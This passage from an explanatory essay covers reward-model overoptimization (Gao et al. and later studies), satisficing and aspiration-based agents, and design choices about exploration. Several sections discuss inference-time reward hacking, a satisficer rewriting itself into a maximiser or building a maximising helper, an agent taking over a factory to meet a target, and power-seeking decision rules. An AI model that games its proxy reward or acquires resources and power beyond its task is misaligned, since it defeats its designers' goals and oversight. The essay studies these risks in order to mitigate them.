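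Here $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the original model, which measures how much the selection changes the answers users see. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks where the slope $a - 2bd$ is zero, at $d = a/(2b)$.

With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$. The divergence there is 6.25, and reaching it takes about 1,400 answers.

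| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

A program that stops at 100 answers gets 94% of the best possible quality, and one that continues to 60,000 gets 93%. The benefit would disappear completely only at about 200 billion answers. In this example, the limit on searching can be wrong by a factor of ten without much loss.

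Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they checked them for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, $d(a - b\ln d)$, with its own coefficients. Reinforcement learning also reached its peak at a much larger divergence, so a limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Penalizing divergence had about the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early.

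Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and go on preferring longer ones after the extra length has stopped helping. Random errors alone don't explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, high scores would be partly luck, but answers with higher scores would still be better on average.

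### What later studies confirmed and changed

The same problem appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

A safe limit on searching depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model. The highest true quality achieved grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data helped less than the last. For the smallest reward models, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well.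 Their theory suggests raising the permitted divergence in line with $\ln M$ when the reward model is retrained on more data.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Whether or Where* that whether more selection eventually lowers true quality depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If errors follow a normal distribution and don't depend on quality, true quality keeps improving. If huge errors are common enough, an extremely high score almost always comes from an error and gives no information about the answer, so true quality eventually returns to the average of a random pick. It can end up even lower if the errors are largest for bad answers.

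Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in public data with 32 answers per question, and that all of them occurred in code generation. But the result of picking the best of $n$ answers depends mostly on the top $1/n$ of scores, so a test with 32 answers is weak evidence about a search through 1,000. Gui and colleagues also ran a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, in which they hid the question from one reward model. The best number of answers dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy at 256 was 6 percentage points below its peak.

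A program that stops at the first sign of decline can also stop too soon. One of the possible curves in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows true quality falling at first and later improving.

Another option is to change how the program selects an answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the principle of pessimism, the reverse of an exploration bonus, by valuing an option below its estimate when the estimate is unreliable. The study reports that ordinary best-of-n selection got better and then worse as the number of answers grew, while the pessimistic version kept improving. If this holds more widely, a program could search longer without over-optimising, and the case for settling would be weaker.

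None of this shows that a program should take the first acceptable answer. A very demanding target requires as much selection as a very large $n$ and exposes the program to the same errors, so a target helps only if it is low enough to end the search before those errors dominate.

### Passing a target from step to step

Aspiration-based Q-learning, which Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators developed in 2023, gives an agent a target for the total reward it earns over many steps. The agent tries to match this target on average, so it is not quite a satisficer, which would accept any total above the target.

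Ordinary Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The aspiration-based agent instead chooses between actions at random, with probabilities set so that its average reward meets a target. If the target is 10 and its two actions are worth 4 and 12, it takes the second with probability $(10-4)/(12-4) = 0.75$, which gives an average of 10.

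After each step, the agent needs a new target for the rest of the task. Subtracting the reward it has just received from the old target doesn't always work. Suppose the target is 10 points and the first action pays either 14 or 2, with equal probability. Afterwards, the agent can collect any number of further points from 0 to 10. If it gets 2, it collects 8 more and finishes with 10. If it gets 14, it would have to collect −4, which is impossible, so it finishes with 14. Its average is 12, above the target of 10.

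A method called aspiration rescaling keeps the new target within reach. Before the first reward arrives, the agent's average total could be anything from 8 to 18, and its target is 20% of the way up that range:

$$\lambda = \frac{10-8}{18-8} = 0.2.$$

The agent then aims 20% of the way up whatever range is available next. In this example, it aims for 2 more points after either reward, so its total is 16 or 4 and the average is exactly 10.

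However, someone who needs at least 10 points every time would be better off with subtraction, which gives 10 or 14. An agent that reaches its target only on average may fall far short in half its runs.

Heitzig's group tested the method on repeated bandit problems, a small boat-racing game and an empty room with an exit. It showed promise on bandits but did poorly on harder tasks. The agent's reward estimates were too low early in training, so it chose high-reward actions at the start of each attempt and overshot its target. It later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each attempt. As it explored less, it could get stuck with behaviour that missed the target, a problem that maximising agents also face.

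Simple subtraction was more stable than rescaling. Ordinary Q-learning needs only to rank the best action first, but rescaling needs accurate values for the action and for both ends of the range. A later version of rescaling learned the two ends separately. With ten times as much training, it matched subtraction on the bandit problem and the boat race but still did poorly in the empty room.

There are also few guarantees for agents that must learn how their actions change the situation. *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning* (Michel, 2024) extends a satisficing bandit algorithm to longer tasks, but only those where taking the same action in the same situation always leads to the same next situation.

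### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, objected that a target may not restrain an agent that can rewrite itself. Suppose an agent's target is an expected nine paperclips. A maximiser would produce at least as many on average as a satisficer. The agent could therefore meet its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser, which may be easier than working out a detailed plan.

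A reader gave an example in which the agent has to rewrite itself. A contestant on a game show needs an expected total of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, but she gets ten if she refuses them. A satisficer would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the expected total to nine. The contestant can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser.

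She could avoid this by choosing her whole plan before the toss and sticking to it. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser. But she has to choose the best plan only because no other meets her target. With a target of 8.5, she could accept the nine.

Other readers blamed the way Armstrong defined the target. An agent that wants an expected nine paperclips should accept a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, which gives an average of ten but almost certainly yields none. If the goal is capped so that paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing, the same gamble is worth only 0.000009 paperclips.

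Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped goal is still a maximiser and might obsessively count the paperclips it already has. If it is 99.9% sure that there are nine, another count can make it slightly surer. Penalising the agent for making too many paperclips wouldn't remove the incentive to keep counting, but limiting how sure it has to be would. Some satisficing bandit algorithms do something similar by tolerating a certain chance of error.

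The argument about rewriting is weaker than its title suggests. It shows that an agent can usually rewrite itself as a maximiser and still meet its target, but an agent that can already reach its target has no reason to prefer that option. Whether it would rewrite itself depends on how it chooses among acceptable actions.

Armstrong objected in 2015 that a satisficer's behaviour beyond its target is undefined. An agent that needs nine paperclips could buy a box or take over a factory, and both would meet the target. The choice then depends on something else, such as the order in which the agent considers its options. Shopping agents have shown a mild version of this problem by buying acceptable products that the shop had placed near the top.

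Choosing at random among acceptable options may not be safe either. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), many decision rules based on expected reward tend to keep options open, including some that don't maximise it. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive gives access to more outcomes, so these rules favour it under most reward functions. Similarly, if most ways to meet a target require a lot of resources, an agent that picks one at random will probably acquire those resources.

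### Specifying what happens beyond the target

A designer can reply to Armstrong by specifying what the agent should do with its remaining freedom. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, developed a planning algorithm of this kind. The user describes a set of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The program then works through three steps:

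1. It estimates which average totals are still achievable from each situation.
2. It picks a mixture of actions that keeps the acceptable results achievable.
3. Where several mixtures would do, it uses further criteria to choose a cautious one.

Dima and colleagues proved that the agent meets any achievable target of this kind on average. The agent plans with a known model of its environment and doesn't have to learn the values as it goes, which overcomes the difficulty of passing on the target. This also answers the objection about undefined behaviour, but only for situations the model covers.

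The guarantee covers only what the model includes. If the agent writes a shopping program that buys ten pieces of fruit and then keeps buying, the plan looks perfect in a model that ends at the tenth piece. One of Armstrong's readers raised the same concern about a satisficer that builds a maximising helper, which might keep going after the satisficer has stopped.

The cautious criteria, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristics, can also fail. An agent told to minimize its side effects could go to extremes to reduce them further, so this criterion may need its own limit.

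### Stop, keep exploring or simulate?

An agent that has met its target could stop, keep exploring within a fixed budget, or explore only in simulation. No study seems to have compared all three directly, but the evidence on each suggests where it would work best.

An agent that stops exploring once it reaches its target avoids any harm from further exploration, but it misses every improvement above the target, including those that appear later if its environment changes. How well stopping works also depends heavily on the target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a way to set one for training language models. Researchers first train without a limit, find the proxy score at which true quality stops improving, and repeat this several times. The real training run then aims for the lowest of those scores. This method requires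 a good measure of true quality, which is usually expensive or unavailable.

A single target may also be wrong for most questions. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) found that typical reward scores varied so much between questions that a fixed threshold was inadequate. Its method sets each question's threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores that the model's answers to that question would receive.

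An agent that explores for a fixed number of tries can find improvements while losing few successes. Suppose an agent has 10,000 choices left and knows that its current arm succeeds 70% of the time. It tries an 80% arm and a 50% arm 50 times each. These 100 tries average 65 successes instead of 70. The 80% arm has about a 94% chance of succeeding more than 70% of the time in its trial, and switching to it then gains about 990 successes on average over the remaining 9,900 choices.

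But if the arms are headlines and a success is a click, the 80% headline may be misleading. Showing it to 50 people does limited harm, but adopting it for the other 9,900 could do a lot. The agent should need stronger evidence to adopt a headline than to try it, preferably evidence closer to the real goal, such as whether readers finish the article.

A budget doesn't need a target score, but someone still has to choose its size. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to set a limit on the number of answers and the other half to check whether the limit helped. In best-of-n selection, the unused answers do no harm because nobody acts on them. But when every trial has real consequences, limiting the number of trials isn't enough, because a single one may do permanent damage.

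**Simulation** avoids that damage if the simulated actions have no outside effects, but the agent can discover only improvements that the simulator represents. It may also favour plans that look good only because of the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator wrongly scores 1% of plans above every sound plan. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans has about a 10% chance of choosing a faulty one. With 100 plans the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The number of plans the agent compares therefore needs a limit in simulation too.

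Even a perfect simulator wouldn't correct a bad proxy reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that already knows exactly how its environment works. It proves that under certain conditions, maximising a fixed proxy for good outcomes still leads to disaster, while random or simple behaviour is safe. It also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. This supports limiting agents' capabilities in general, but it doesn't tell a designer how much to limit them.

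| Design | Missed improvements | Harm while exploring | Dependence on a well-chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Everything above the target | None once the agent has stopped | High |
| Fixed budget | Those it doesn't find within the budget | Limited only if the budget covers damage as well as trials | Low, but the budget matters |
| Simulation only | Those the simulator leaves out | None from the trials, but a faulty plan can do harm in use | Low, but the search needs a limit |

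For most tasks where mistakes are small and reversible, a modest amount of exploration looks best. An agent managing a power grid should instead search a limited number of plans in simulation and test the chosen one carefully before relying on it. Stopping exploration altogether makes sense when results above the target have no value, as with a cloud service whose users wouldn't notice further improvement. Even then, the agent should keep checking that it still meets the target.
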